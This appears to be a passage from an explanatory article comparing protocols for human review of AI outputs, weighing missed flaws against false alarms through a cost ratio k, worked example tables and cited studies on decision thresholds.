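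| *k* | AI accepts if the probability of a flaw is below | AI rejects if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 13% |

As missed flaws become more harmful, the AI should accept far fewer outputs without a human check and reject more. These limits assume that the AI's probabilities are accurate and that evaluators do equally well on every kind of case. Accounting for the time human checks take would narrow the range of cases that go to people.

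To compare all five protocols, suppose an evaluator takes one minute per output with no aid or with aid A, and a minute and a half with aid B because there is more to read. Under routing, the AI decides 600 outputs, accepting 20 flawed ones and rejecting 10 sound ones. Unaided evaluators judge the other 400, missing 15 flaws and raising 35 false alarms. In the last protocol, evaluators give a verdict before seeing aid A, which adds half a minute per output, and the 80 changed verdicts go to the reviewer. A false alarm again counts as 20 lost minutes.

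| Protocol | Missed flaws | False alarms | Minutes | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30 | 90 | 1,000 | 170 | 290 | 740 |
| Evidence only (B) | 25 | 75 | 1,500 | 175 | 275 | 650 |
| Verdict with reasoning (A) | 40 | 40 | 1,000 | 130 | 290 | 890 |
| Routing by confidence | 35 | 45 | 400 | 100 | 240 | 765 |
| Aid A with second review | 24 | 55 | 1,740 | 166 | 262 | 622 |

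Routing has the lowest cost of the five until *k* reaches 7, mostly because it saves time. Above that, second review costs less. At a *k* of 20, restoring all 80 rejections without a review would cost even less, at 575. Routing does badly at high values of *k* partly because nobody looks at the 20 flawed outputs that the AI accepts alone. A company with a high *k* could, however, lower the AI's limit for accepting.

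Counting time also changes the earlier thresholds. Aid B now beats aid A only when *k* exceeds 4, and beats no aid only when *k* exceeds 2. Using no aid is never the cheapest option here, but it would be sensible for a company that had only aid A, had a *k* above 5 and couldn't afford to record two verdicts.

These rankings depend on invented numbers, and a company would need to substitute its own. If evaluators are scarce, avoiding a false alarm might be worth only 5 minutes of their time instead of 20, which would make all the slower protocols look worse. AI runs also cost money. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assigns separate costs to collecting an item, asking an AI about it and asking a person about it, then looks for the cheapest way to meet a required error rate.

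Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include such costs when nobody knows what a minute is worth. The overseer asks how many cases it would be worth checking with a perfect test to find one true problem. If the answer is 100, the overseer subtracts 1/100 from the protocol's net benefit. This matches the unaided evaluators here when *k* is 5, because one missed flaw is then worth 100 one-minute checks.

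Lehner and Yeo simulated another way to limit how often people use an aid, in which the person judges every case first and consults the AI only when unsure. This would save some of the reading time in a two-stage protocol, but the AI could not correct mistakes that the person made confidently.

### Where *k* comes from

Sometimes an existing rule implies how much worse one error is than the other. Under British guidelines, doctors should refer patients for cancer investigation if their risk is at least 3%. Cruz and Korthauer (2025), in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients*, point out that this makes a missed cancer about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. They used that ratio to assess a blood test that missed about a third of cancers in patients with symptoms. Earlier researchers had concluded that the test needed improvement before doctors could use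 it to rule out referrals. At the 3% threshold, the test was already better than referring everyone, with a net saving of about 18,000 unnecessary referrals per 100,000 patients after counting the missed cancers. At thresholds of 2% or below, which make a missed cancer at least 49 times as bad, referring everyone was better.

A company with no such rule can ask people to choose between concrete outcomes. Lehner and Yeo suggest forced choices for valuing AI errors. To find *k*, the company might ask, "Would you let one flawed output through to avoid three false alarms? What about four?" The number at which someone's answer changes is their *k*. Describing the flaw helps, because a misspelled name and a security hole shouldn't have the same value. If flaws differ widely in seriousness, the company can give each type its own *k* and add up the costs.

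*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that unequal error rates can be justified when one error does more damage, but warns that decision-makers may also prefer them for selfish reasons. A company pays for its evaluators' time and for delays caused by false alarms, while its users or the public may bear most of the damage from missed flaws. The company therefore has an incentive to choose a low *k*, which in the example means choosing aid A. People who would be harmed by missed flaws should help choose *k*, and everyone should agree on its value before seeing which protocol it favors.

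People can choose a protocol without agreeing on an exact value of *k*. If one group thinks *k* is 3 and another thinks it is 30, both would find that aid B has lower error costs than aid A or no aid. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* takes this approach to a program that flags possible cancers. It sets a range of thresholds from 5% to 30% in advance, because a single threshold would hide how much the result depends on the cost ratio. Those thresholds correspond to values of *k* from 19 down to 7/3, and aid B is at least as good as aid A over that whole range.

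Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, turn the idea into a statistical test that shows, for each cost ratio, whether the data favor the aid, favor going without it, or are inconclusive. They applied their method to a randomized trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in only some bail hearings. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, in particular by recommending cash bail for more people who would not have offended if released.

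Their method also works when a company learns which accepted outputs were flawed, because users complain, but never learns which rejected outputs were sound. If the company assigns outputs to the two protocols at random, both groups should contain about the same share of sound work, so any rise in correct acceptances must equal the fall in false alarms. In the example, aid A raises correct acceptances from 810 to 860, so it must have prevented 50 false alarms. Evaluators using it also miss 10 more flaws, so aid A is worse than no aid when *k* exceeds 5.

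People who refuse to assign a weight to missed flaws can set a limit on them instead. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) automates as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a cap. Of the outputs that evaluators accept in the example, 3.6% are flawed with no aid, 4.4% with aid A and 2.9% with aid B. A 3% cap would allow only aid B. A 5% cap would allow all three options, and evaluators would then release the most work with aid A. Choosing a cap still gives missed flaws a weight, but less openly.

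Setting separate limits on losses and missed corrections also avoids having to agree on *k*. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* tested different limits in a crowdsourcing task and found that a stricter limit on missed corrections led people to recover the right answer more often.

### How much the thresholds can move

The value of *k* isn't the only uncertain number. The thresholds also depend on how much of the work is flawed. If evaluators make each type of error at the same rates as before, they change like this (ignoring time):

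| Share of outputs that are flawed | B beats A when *k* exceeds | A is worse than no aid when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.7 | 55 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

An aid that makes evaluators more lenient is therefore least risky when flaws are rare. A company with a *k* of 10 should prefer aid A if 1% of its outputs are flawed and aid B if 5% are. The company might need to switch protocols as its AI improves, or use different ones for easy and difficult work.

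The threshold between the two aids is also uncertain because the example includes only 100 flawed outputs. Evaluators missed 15 more flaws with aid A than with aid B. If separate groups of evaluators produced those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28. Even if the difference in false alarms is exactly 35, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16.

Flip counts can narrow such ranges when the same evaluators judge before and after seeing the aid. Suppose evaluators miss 10 more flaws with aid A than with no aid. If the two conditions used separate groups, the interval for that difference is about −3 to 23. If the same evaluators judged both times, missing 20 flaws they had caught before and catching 10 they had missed, the interval is about −1 to 21. This narrower interval still includes zero, so the data don't quite rule out that aid A does no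 net harm on flawed work.

The best remedy is to test more flawed outputs. With 500 instead of 100, and the same error rates, the threshold between aids A and B would lie between about 1.7 and 3.8. The company would then have to reweight the results to match the real share of flawed work before calculating costs.
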